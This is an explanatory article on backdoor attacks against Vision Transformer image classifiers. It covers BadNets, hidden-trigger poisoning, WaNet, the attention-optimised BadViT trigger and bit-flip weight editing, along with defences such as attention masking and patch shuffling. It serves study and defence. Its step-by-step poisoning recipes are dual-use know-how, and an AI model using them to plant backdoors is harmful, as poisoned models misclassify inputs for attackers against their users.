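# Backdoor attacks on Vision Transformers and why most of them use data poisoning

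## Vision Transformers, backdoors and the three ways to insert one

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is an image model that divides a picture into equal square patches and uses attention to calculate how much each patch influences the others. ViTs are now a standard design for image classification, alongside the older convolutional networks. Both can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input pattern switches on. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign model might label ordinary stop signs correctly but give any stop sign with a particular sticker the label the attacker picked.

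An attacker can insert a backdoor through the model's training data, through the training process, or by changing the stored weights directly. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety at Scale*, a survey of attacks on large models, that most existing backdoor attacks on ViTs use data poisoning, which means they go through the training data. Whether that is true, and why, depends partly on how one classifies the attacks, since an attacker can combine poisoned images with control over the training or the weights.

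### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the Transformer, an architecture for text, to images with as few changes as possible. A text Transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. To get such a sequence from an image of H by W pixels, a ViT cuts it into patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

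A colour patch of this size holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce a vector, called a token, which represents the patch from then on. The model also adds a learned vector to each token to encode the patch's position, because attention alone does not account for order. It places one extra token, the class token, before the other 196. The class token does not correspond to any part of the image, but the classification layer uses only this token's final state, so anything that affects the label must do so through it.

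From each token the model then computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplication with learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of q, k and v, attention is

softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

where d is the length of one query or key. Take a single token. The product of its query with the key of every token, its own included, gives 197 scores. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the average of all 197 values under those weights. Nothing in the formula caps the weight that a single token can receive, so a patch whose key matches the queries of all the other tokens can dominate every one of the 197 averages.

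ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2020 paper, has twelve layers and 86 million weights. Each layer runs twelve of these attention calculations in parallel, with d = 64, and then a small network processes each token separately.

A convolutional layer, by contrast, combines only neighbouring pixels, so a small pattern in one corner affects the far side of the image only after several layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in a trained ViT, some attention heads in the lowest layers already attend to much of the image. An attacker's pattern that fills one patch, about half a percent of the image's area, can therefore in principle alter the class token within a single layer.

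### What a backdoor is and how to measure it

A trigger is the pattern that activates a backdoor. It can be a visible sticker, a faint texture blended over the whole image, a slight warp, or a natural object such as a pair of glasses. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give any image with the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write T(x) for the image x with the trigger applied, and define three quantities that nearly every paper in the field reports. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

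Suppose an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, so the poisoning rate is 1%. The trained model classifies 9,600 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly, which gives it a clean accuracy of 96%. That would not raise suspicion, because Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured 96.56% for a ViT-Base trained on this dataset with no attack in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. When someone adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class, the model puts 8,910 of them into the target class, so the attack success rate is 99%.

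These numbers are hard to compare across papers because they aren't always calculated the same way. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) excluded images of the target class from their triggered test set, as in the example above, because they wanted to count changed predictions. If those images were included, a perfectly accurate clean model that ignores the trigger would still score 10% on ten equally sized classes. Truong and colleagues also gave their poisoning rate as a share of the target class alone, so their 10% setting on a dataset of flower photographs is only about 2% of all training images.

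Behind every backdoor stands a training objective with two parts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat the problem as one model learning two tasks at once. In simplified notation, with f for the model, y for the correct label, t for the target class and L for the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the wanted one), the aim is to make

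a · L(f(x), y) + b · L(f(T(x)), t)

as small as possible. The left-hand term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the right-hand term rewards the target class on triggered ones. The terms pull against each other, because x and T(x) may differ by a few pixels and yet need different labels. A model can satisfy both only if its output comes to depend on the trigger.

An attacker who controls the training can choose the weights a and b directly. If the attacker can only plant images in a dataset, the share of poisoned images determines the weights. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ordinary training on the average loss amounts to a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. This is why the poisoning rate matters so much in papers on data poisoning and hardly appears in papers on other backdoor attacks.

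### Three routes, by what the attacker controls

In **data poisoning**, the attacker changes only training examples, and the victim trains the model with its own code. The attacker needs a way to get images into the dataset, but no access to the training machine or the finished model. In the simplest version, the attacker also gives the altered images the target label. In a clean-label attack, every altered image keeps its correct label, so the tampering is harder to notice when checking labels by eye.

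The usual starting point is *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They pick training images at random, add copies with the trigger and the attacker's label, and train as usual. On handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, they tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. They also attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. It also misread a real stop sign near their office that had a Post-it note on it.

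In **training manipulation**, the attacker controls part of the training process, such as the loss or the weight updates, or runs all of it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can insert a backdoor by altering only the code that computes the loss, as a malicious contributor to an open-source library might, without seeing the training data, the run or the resulting model. At each step, the altered code copies images from the current batch, stamps the trigger on the copies in memory, computes the losses for the clean and triggered images, and solves a small optimisation problem to find good values for their weights, a and b. A convolutional network trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reached 65.3% accuracy, the same as without the backdoor, and the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered images. The dataset on disk stays clean,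 so a search for poisoned pictures finds nothing. However, anyone who reviews the source code can see the malicious lines, and the extra computation takes time and memory.

**Parameter editing** changes stored weights directly, so the attacker need not have been involved in the original training. *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan; Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an attack on a network already in use. The attacker is white-box, meaning that he knows the architecture and all the weights. He first finds the connections in the last layer that matter most for the target class, then designs a trigger that drives the neurons behind them to high values. Next he computes offline which weight bits to change so that triggered images are classified as the target class and clean ones keep their labels. To change the bits, the method relies on Rowhammer, a known attack in which rapid repeated access to a memory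 chip flips bits stored in it. On CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of 88 million bits sent 92% of the triggered test images to the target class. Clean accuracy dropped below the original 91.9% for every target class, though in the best case only to 91.68%.

### Where the borders blur

Truong and colleagues drew the same three-way distinction in 2020, but other researchers classify attacks differently. Wu and colleagues use two groups, based on whether the attacker can only alter data or also controls the training. Abbasi and colleagues separate poisoned data from modified weights and add a group for triggers generated at test time, but have no separate group for manipulated training. WaNet, which uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, therefore counts as control over training for Wu and colleagues but as dataset poisoning for Abbasi and colleagues.

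The trouble comes from an attacker who runs the training and also uses triggered images. This combination is common because the right-hand term of the objective cannot be computed without such images. BadNets is an example. Researchers remember it as the first poisoning attack, and Wu and colleagues list it as a poisoning attack, but the attacker Gu and colleagues describe in it is a dishonest company or individual to whom the user has handed all of the training. This attacker may add poisoned images, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. In some digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge, and in a later experiment they multiplied selected weights to strengthen the backdoor.

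The use of triggered images therefore doesn't show that an attack is data poisoning. Even the bit-flipping attack uses them. For CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues assume a batch of 128 test images, and they choose which bits to flip by optimising on those images with and without the trigger. If we counted every attack that uses triggered images as poisoning, we would include all three of the early examples above.

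A better test is whether the backdoor would still form if the victim received only the altered images and trained on them with its own code. If it would, the attack is data poisoning, whoever ran the experiment. If the backdoor depends on a special loss, unusual updates or the attacker's own training run, the attack is training manipulation. If the attacker writes new weights into the model instead of relying on ordinary training to change them, it is parameter editing. Most of the BadNets experiments count as data poisoning under this test. The runs with adjusted settings are less clear, because the model might not have trained properly with ordinary settings.

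### How ViTs reach their users

The routes open to an attacker also depend on how people get their models. Few users of ViTs train one from scratch, because it takes so much computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that training their ViT-Large on a public set of 14 million images takes about 30 days on a cloud machine with eight of Google's TPU cores. Most people instead download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and fine-tune it. They remove the old classification layer, attach a new one with an output for each of their own classes, and continue training on a much smaller dataset.

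Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, compared this practice with training from scratch. On about 3,000 pet photographs, no amount of training from scratch brought a ViT close to the accuracy of a fine-tuned one. On about 30,000 satellite images, a heavy search that used a hundred times as much computation came close to the fine-tuned models' accuracy but did not match it. Since the checkpoints are free, they concluded that fine-tuning takes less computation and gives better results for most practical purposes. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) also treats the reuse of public checkpoints as common practice.

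Many of those checkpoints come from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) found 17,011 image classification models in a search of the site. Transformers made up 42% of the vision models in the paper's resulting collection, about twice the share of convolutional networks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models of all kinds on the site and found long lines of fine-tuned descendants. In the data behind *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 80% of the fine-tuned models came from just 52 of 4,121 base models. That figure includes language models, and the concentration among ViTs alone may differ.

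A user who fine-tunes a shared checkpoint trusts both the pictures in the new dataset and the checkpoint's weights. Poisoned pictures can enter through the small fine-tuning dataset or the large one used to train the checkpoint. Training manipulation and parameter editing can also put a backdoor in the checkpoint, where it has to survive the user's fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 by retraining the last layers of their American sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before retraining, the scores fell to 68.3% on ordinary signs and 45.1% on triggered signs. This was a mild test because the convolutional layers, which contain those neurons, stayed fixed during retraining.

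## Standard poisoning attacks tried on Vision Transformers

In June 2022, two groups published tests of poisoning attacks on ViTs, using attacks designed for convolutional networks. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used BadNets and a clean-label method called the hidden-trigger attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) used BadNets, WaNet and two other attacks in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. Neither group designed a trigger to exploit attention, so their results show how well unmodified poisoning attacks work on ViTs.

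### How the hidden-trigger attack makes its images

The poisoned images in a BadNets dataset are easy to spot by eye because the trigger is visible and the label is wrong. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that avoids both signs. In its threat model, the victim downloads a pretrained network and fine-tunes it on images that include some from the attacker. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, and wants the model to classify source images as the target class when the trigger is present. In one of the paper's pairs, the source class is mountain bikes and the target class is iPods.

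The last layer of a network receives features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the picture. If two pictures have nearly the same features, the last layer gives them the same label, however different they look. The attacker therefore makes a picture that looks like an iPod but has nearly the same features as a picture of a mountain bike with the trigger on it.

Let t be a photograph of an iPod, s̃ a photograph of a mountain bike with the trigger pasted on, and f the function that computes the features. The attacker searches for the image z that minimises

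‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖²

while keeping every colour value in z within 16 steps of its value in t, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small are hard to see. However, an image made this way might only help with that one photograph of a bike and that one trigger position. To cover new photographs and positions, the attacker makes many poison images together:

1. Take a batch of target-class photographs as the starting images.
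2. Take an equal number of source-class photographs and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Pair each starting image with the closest triggered photograph, measured by features, using each photograph once.
4. Adjust each image slightly so that its features move towards those of its partner, then undo any change that exceeds the 16-step limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 with newly drawn source photographs until the features are close.

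The attacker then publishes the images labeled as iPods, which is what they show. During fine-tuning, the last layer learns to classify them as iPods, and it gives bikes with the trigger the same label because their features are close to those of the published images. The trigger never appears in the training data. Making 100 of these images took about five minutes on one graphics card.

Saha and colleagues tested their hidden-trigger attack on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by retraining its last layer to tell two classes apart. With 100 poison images added to 800 clean ones in the target class, the network classified 98.2% of ordinary images correctly but only 43.7% of source images with the trigger. With the same number of BadNets images, accuracy on source images with the trigger was 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

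The attack depends on the features changing little during fine-tuning. In a variant that matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three. The attacker also needs a copy of the pretrained network to compute f, so must know or guess which checkpoint the victim will use.

### ImageNet with one retrained layer

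For each of ten pairs of source and target classes, Subramanya and colleagues added 600 poison images to ImageNet, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. But all 600 images carry the target label, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 images on average, so they make up nearly a third of the enlarged target class. They then trained only the network's last layer, for ten passes through the data. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the target label to a source-class image with a 30 by 30 pixel trigger.

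On ViT-Base, BadNets succeeded on 69.6% of triggered images and the hidden-trigger attack on 61.4%. Clean accuracy fell from about 79.1% to 78.8% with BadNets and did not noticeably change with the hidden trigger. A follow-up paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, added WaNet and compared more architectures:

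| Model | Type | Accuracy with no attack | BadNets success | Hidden-trigger success | WaNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ViT | 79.1% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| CaiT | deeper ViT variant | 82.3% | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% |
| PatchConv | convolutions, then attention | 82.1% | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 71.6% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% |
| ResNet18 | convolutional | 66.7% | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% |
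| ResNet50 | convolutional | 73.9% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| ResMLP | patches, no attention | 74.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% |

The average success rate of the three attacks was 57.6% on ViT-Base and between 39.8% and 43.6% on the convolutional networks. Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust architecture they tested, although the attacks' average success rate was slightly higher on CaiT, at 59.9%.

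Results varied a lot between class pairs. The hidden-trigger attack made ViT-Base misclassify 32% of can openers as cockatoos but 84% of electric locomotives as tiger beetles. The choice of pairs doesn't explain the gap between architectures, though, because the attack did better on ViT-Base than on ResNet50 for nine of the ten pairs and equally well for the tenth.

To test whether attention is responsible, the group replaced the attention layers of a smaller ViT with the layers ResMLP uses to mix information between patches. The mixing weights in these layers are fixed after training, whereas attention calculates new weights for each image and can therefore give a patch with a trigger unusual influence. The average attack success rate fell from 50.9% to 37.4%. Accuracy with no attack also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, but this probably does not fully explain the drop in attack success, because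 ResNet18 is less accurate than ResMLP and much easier to attack.

### Smaller datasets with more poison

Doan and colleagues used three smaller datasets: CIFAR-10; GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs; and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They started from models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, altered up to 10% of the training images, gave them the target label and fine-tuned the models on the poisoned data. Besides ViT, they tested DeiT, a ViT trained with a recipe designed for smaller datasets, and three convolutional networks.

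BadNets had a success rate on ViT of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.5% on GTSRB and 98.0% on TinyImageNet. The best result on a convolutional network was one to two percentage points lower on each dataset. The ViTs also kept high clean accuracy, for example 98.9% on CIFAR-10. Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. Their BadNets results support this for the original ViT, but on TinyImageNet the attack was slightly less successful on DeiT (95.8%) than on two of the convolutional networks (96.2% and 96.9%).

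They also ran WaNet, which uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) make the warp by laying a 4 by 4 grid of points over the image and giving each point a small random shift. They interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel, and limit the shifts so that none reaches outside the picture. They use the same warp for every image. When they asked people to tell altered images from real ones, the people were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and at most 7.7% of the time with four earlier kinds of trigger.

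Networks that learned from these warped images alone tended to pick up tiny pixel artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing detector could find the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran therefore also applied other random warps to 20% of the images and kept their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would lead to the target class. Another 10% of the images had the chosen warp and the target label.

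In Doan and colleagues' experiments, WaNet succeeded on more than 98% of triggered images for every model and dataset, so the success rates are too close to rank the architectures. WaNet may have somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images, since ViT's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was 77.5% with WaNet and 86.5% with BadNets.

Subramanya and colleagues got a WaNet success rate of only 41.8% on ViT-Base. This doesn't contradict Doan and colleagues' results, because the two setups differ in many ways. Doan and colleagues could poison up to 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, while Subramanya and colleagues used 600 poisoned images among more than a million and trained only the last layer. The other layers weren't trained on the poisoned images, so they couldn't become sensitive to WaNet's faint warp.

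Both groups found BadNets more effective on the original ViT than on the convolutional networks, but by very different margins. More recent work suggests that this ranking depends on the task and the amount of poison. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied backdoored ViT-Base models from the public BackdoorBench collection. At a poisoning rate of 1%, some of the attacks succeeded on only about 40% to 70% of triggered images, and lower rates generally failed. The 0.05% rate that was enough on ImageNet is therefore not typical. That attack was probably easier because it had to work for only one source class.

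*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, using driving scenes. ViT-Base and DeiT learned small triggers less reliably than Swin-T, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, but they were still clearly vulnerable. The paper attributes the difference to attention across the whole image, which can obscure a small trigger. Subramanya and colleagues argue the reverse, that attention lets a small trigger dominate. Their evidence is more direct because they replaced the attention layers, but it only covers classification.

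### Masking what the model attends to

The attention that gives a trigger its influence can also reveal its location. Subramanya and colleagues used GradRollout to find which parts of an image led a ViT to its prediction. GradRollout weights the attention in each layer by how strongly that attention affects the predicted class's score, then combines the layers into a heat map. On ViTs, the hottest area usually lay on the trigger, even in the hidden-trigger attack, where the training images never contained the trigger. The usual heat-map methods for convolutional networks mostly highlighted other areas.

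Their defence runs the model once, places a black square over the image area with the highest heatmap values, and runs the model again. On ViT-Base, this cut the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack from 61.4% to 16.4%. The model also correctly classified 66% of the triggered images after masking, up from 21.4%. On ResNet50, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, because the square usually missed the trigger.

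The square also hides useful parts of clean images, so clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9% on ViT-Base, from 81.7% to 74.2% on CaiT, and by more than ten points on each convolutional network. Running the model twice doubles the inference time for every image. The defender also has to guess the trigger's size. The defence worked best when the square was the same size as the trigger, but other sizes from 10 to 70 pixels a side also helped.

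In the follow-up paper, Subramanya and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by also removing the most influential region of each image during training. In the best version, they dropped the tokens for that region. The attack succeeded 42% of the time before masking and 8% after it, and accuracy on clean source-class images after masking was 82.7%, compared with 73.2% for the ordinary ViT. However, this version requires the victim to change the training procedure, so it can't be applied to just any finished ViT.

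Masking did little against WaNet, whose trigger covers the whole image. It lowered the attack's success rate from 41.8% to 36.0%, while masking a random area instead lowered it to 39.6%.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues look for triggers by damaging the image and checking whether the model's prediction changes. They divide the image into a grid, for example 8 by 8 squares, which need not match the model's patches. PatchDrop removes some squares at random, and PatchShuffle rearranges them. Both operate on the image before the model adds position vectors, so a moved square gets the position vector of its new place.

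PatchDrop and shuffling catch different triggers. A ViT can often recognise an ordinary object with many squares missing. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, its accuracy fell only slightly when Doan and colleagues removed almost half the picture. A backdoor with a small local trigger is easier to disrupt, so PatchDrop changes the model's answer more often on triggered images than on clean ones. Shuffling catches triggers spread over the whole picture, such as the artificial reflection used by the ReFool attack. It scrambles the object but leaves enough of the reflection for the backdoor to work, so the answer changes less often than on a clean image.

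The detector applies each operation to an image several times and counts how often the model's answer changes. It flags the image if PatchDrop changes the answer unusually often or PatchShuffle changes it unusually rarely. The defender sets these limits at the 90th percentile of the PatchDrop counts and the 10th percentile of the PatchShuffle counts, measured on fewer than 1,000 clean images.

Against BadNets on ViT, the detector caught 90% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 95% on GTSRB and 96% on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues reported a false alarm rate below 3% on ViTs, but the detector flagged 35% of clean images on TinyImageNet. Against ReFool, it caught 84% to 91% of triggered images and flagged 4% to 17% of clean ones. The detector also takes more computation than masking. With T trials of each operation, the model must process 2T altered copies of every image as well as the original.

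The same method can clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a model for 50 passes over the poisoned data, removed every image the detector flagged, and trained again on the rest. The success rate of a local-trigger attack on ViT fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on the other two datasets, roughly what random guessing would give. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on ViT but by almost nine points on one of the convolutional networks, where the detector probably discarded many more clean images.

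Karayalçin and colleagues write that both groups' defences work well only against local triggers. The weak result for masking against WaNet fits this claim. But the claim seems to understate how well PatchShuffle works, given the ReFool results, though those cover only one kind of whole-image trigger.

### What the attacker had to control

Doan and colleagues describe an attacker who can add examples to the training set but can't change the architecture, the training settings or the finished system. Subramanya and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the training procedure in their hidden-trigger experiments. Their BadNets runs use only altered images and ordinary training, so these experiments count as data poisoning.

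It is less clear whether WaNet counts as data poisoning. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker fully controls training, and their code generates new random warps during training. But the method needs no special loss, and an attacker could save both kinds of warped image in a dataset for someone else to train on. Doan and colleagues treat it this way, assuming the attacker supplies only data.

An attacker doesn't need a new method when a victim switches from a convolutional network to a ViT. The same triggers worked, and the attacker did not need to change the training code or the weights. However, the attacker can't control how the victim trains. This matters most for the hidden-trigger attack, because Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer. Their results don't show whether the attack would still work if the victim fine-tuned the whole ViT, which would change the features that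 the poison images imitate.

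## BadViT and Megatron: poisoned images made for attention

BadViT, a 2023 attack, uses a trigger designed for attention, whereas the 2022 tests used triggers designed for convolutional networks. Before building the attack, *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares how readily ViTs and convolutional networks learn ordinary triggers.

They took models already trained on ImageNet: the tiny and small versions of DeiT (DeiT-T and DeiT-S) and two ResNets. They added a trigger to 10% of the ImageNet training images, gave these images the target label, and fine-tuned each model for a single pass through the data. The trigger was either a white square near the top-left corner or a Hello Kitty picture blended faintly over the whole image. The blended picture had a weight of 2% or 4% in training and 20% in testing. The attack success rates were:

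| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square filling one patch | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 16-pixel square lying across four patches | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| 32-pixel square filling four patches | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Picture blended at 2% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Picture blended at 4% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

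At a weight of 2%, the blended trigger worked on about 95% of images with the ResNets but only about 21% with the DeiTs. The ResNets also lost seven to ten points of clean accuracy while the DeiTs lost less than one, so the DeiTs seem to have mostly ignored the faint picture. But DeiTs can still learn blended triggers. Doubling the weight raised the success rate on both DeiTs above 91%. The models were also trained for only a single pass, whereas Doan and colleagues' ViTs, which trained for much longer, readily learned WaNet's whole-image warp.

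The white square worked slightly better on the DeiTs than on the ResNets, but only when it lined up with the patches. When Yuan and colleagues moved the 16-pixel square eight pixels down and to the right, its success rate fell by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 on DeiT-S. On the ResNets, which have no patches, it rose by less than a point.

### Why a trigger that fills one patch draws attention

A ViT computes each initial token from the pixels of one patch, so a trigger that fills a patch produces the same initial token in every triggered image. If the trigger instead covers a quarter of each of four patches, the remaining pixels come from the original image. The four tokens then vary from image to image, which gives the model a less consistent signal to learn from.

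Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* that control over a single token can be enough to affect all the others. They argue that in trained ViTs, the queries tend to lie close together, and the keys form a cluster some distance away. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so an attacker who moves the altered token's key towards the queries raises its score for nearly every token at once.

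The softmax function then magnifies the change. If all 197 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5.3 increases its weight to about 50%, and raising it by 9.9 increases its weight to 99%. Training also makes such increases easier. Lovisotto and colleagues measured how much the query and key matrices together can stretch an input. In the first layer, the largest factor was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-Base and 175 in a trained DeiT of the same size.

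Adversarial patterns, which are optimised to make an unpoisoned model misclassify an image, also provide evidence that alignment matters. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin placed such patterns exactly over one patch. The patterns fooled the small DeiT on 61.5% of images but a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings on only 30.6%. Heat maps showed that the patterns drew the DeiT's attention but hardly changed what the ResNet responded to.

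The researchers then moved finished patterns without optimising them again. The patterns fooled the tiny DeiT on about 2.5% of images after a shift of one pixel, and on about 29% after a shift of 16 pixels, which put them exactly over the neighbouring patch. However, patterns optimised for random, unaligned positions still fooled the small DeiT on 47.9% of images, so alignment helps an attacker but isn't essential. The slightly weaker results for Yuan and colleagues' unaligned white square are consistent with this.

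But filling a patch is not enough to attract attention. Gu, Tresp and Qin also applied ordinary image corruptions to patches, and the DeiTs' attention to those patches decreased. An attacker must therefore either rely on poisoned training to teach the model to attend to the trigger or choose a pattern that already attracts attention. BadViT does the latter.

### How BadViT designs its trigger

The idea of optimising for attention came from *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an attack on unmodified models. For each image, *Patch-Fool* selects the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels to increase both the classification error and the attention the patch receives. Yuan and colleagues optimise only for attention. They also use one pattern for all images instead of making a new one for each, and place it in the top-left patch, which usually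 receives little attention.

Let t be the trigger, k the patch it covers, and Aₗ(k) the average attention that all patches give to patch k in layer l. In simplified notation, the attention loss is

L(t) = −Σₗ log Aₗ(k)

with the sum running over all layers. The loss is smallest when the trigger takes all the attention in every layer. The attacker starts with random noise, pastes it over patch k in a batch of images, computes the loss, and works out how each pixel of the trigger affects it. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss and repeats this with new images. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Yuan and colleagues made 20 passes through the ImageNet training set to produce a trigger, which looks like a small coloured mosaic.

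Lovisotto and colleagues found that in ViTs, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to change attention very little. They recommend optimising the scores before the softmax, and criticise Patch-Fool for using the weights after it. BadViT also uses the weights after the softmax, but taking their logarithm probably avoids much of the problem. If a patch has a weight w of 0.5%, a small rise in its score increases w by w(1 − w), or about 0.005, times that rise, but increases log w by 1 − w, or about 0.995, times that rise.

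The remaining steps are the same as in BadNets. The attacker pastes the finished trigger onto some training images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, which is "bullfrog" in most of the experiments. The victim then trains with the ordinary classification loss.

With 10% of the images poisoned and one pass of fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images for three sizes of DeiT and three sizes of LeViT, a design that combines convolutions with attention. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point on the DeiTs and fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points on the LeViTs. Before poisoning, the same models classified at most 0.02% of triggered images as bullfrogs. The pattern therefore attracts attention without making a clean model predict "bullfrog", and the model learns to connect the two only from the poisoned labels. An attacker can also link three triggers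 to three target classes at once, and each trigger then worked on more than 99.8% of images.

The trigger can be smaller than its patch. A version of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of the patch, covering a sixteenth of its area, still succeeded on 99.87% of images. So an optimised pattern seems to need only a few pixels to influence one token enough. The trigger can also be faint. When Yuan and colleagues limited its strength to 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, it worked on 98.05% of images. However, the full-strength version worked only 10.85% of the time on the model trained with this faint trigger, so the attacker can't freely switch between them.

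### How many poisoned images it needs

Yuan and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on DeiT-T and compared the optimised trigger with a white square filling the same patch. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the rates correspond to these numbers of altered images:

| Poisoning rate | Altered images | BadViT success | White-square success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 100% | 96.29% |
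| 4% | 51,200 | 100% | 95.64% |
| 2% | 25,600 | 100% | 94.19% |
| 1% | 12,800 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 2,560 | 95.25% | 0.02% |

The optimised trigger therefore works with about a tenth as many images as the white square needs, and perhaps fewer. But 2,560 images is about twice as many as an average ImageNet class contains, so giving them all the target label roughly triples the size of that class, which anyone who counted the images in each class would notice.

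The comparison probably also understates how well the white square works. Subramanya and colleagues' BadNets attack worked on most triggered images at a poisoning rate of only 0.05%, although with a single source class and ten passes of training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model trains on each poisoned image only once. The sudden drop from 94% to almost zero suggests that the model had too little training to learn the white square at the lower rate. It might have learned it with more passes. An optimised trigger has an advantage because the model attends to it before training begins.

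Longer training, however, can lower clean accuracy. After ten passes at a poisoning rate of 10%, BadViT still succeeded on almost every triggered image, but clean accuracy was 4 to 7 points below that of the clean models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting to the target class, which an attacker can't prevent without control over the length of training.

### What the attacker knows and controls

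BadViT's attacker knows the pretrained model's full architecture and weights and has some of its training data. BadViT counts as data poisoning because the attacker can change some training images and their labels but can't alter the training schedule, the loss or the gradients.

This combination of much knowledge and little control is partly realistic, because anyone can download ImageNet and the public checkpoints. The attacker still has to guess which checkpoint the victim will use and get mislabeled images into the victim's fine-tuning data.

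The attack could work much less well if the attacker guesses the wrong model. Yuan and colleagues show that BadViT works on many kinds of ViT, but they made each trigger for the model they attacked, so their main results assume a correct guess. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that their own adversarial patterns hardly transferred between models. Each of those patterns was specific to one image, though, so BadViT's trigger may transfer better.

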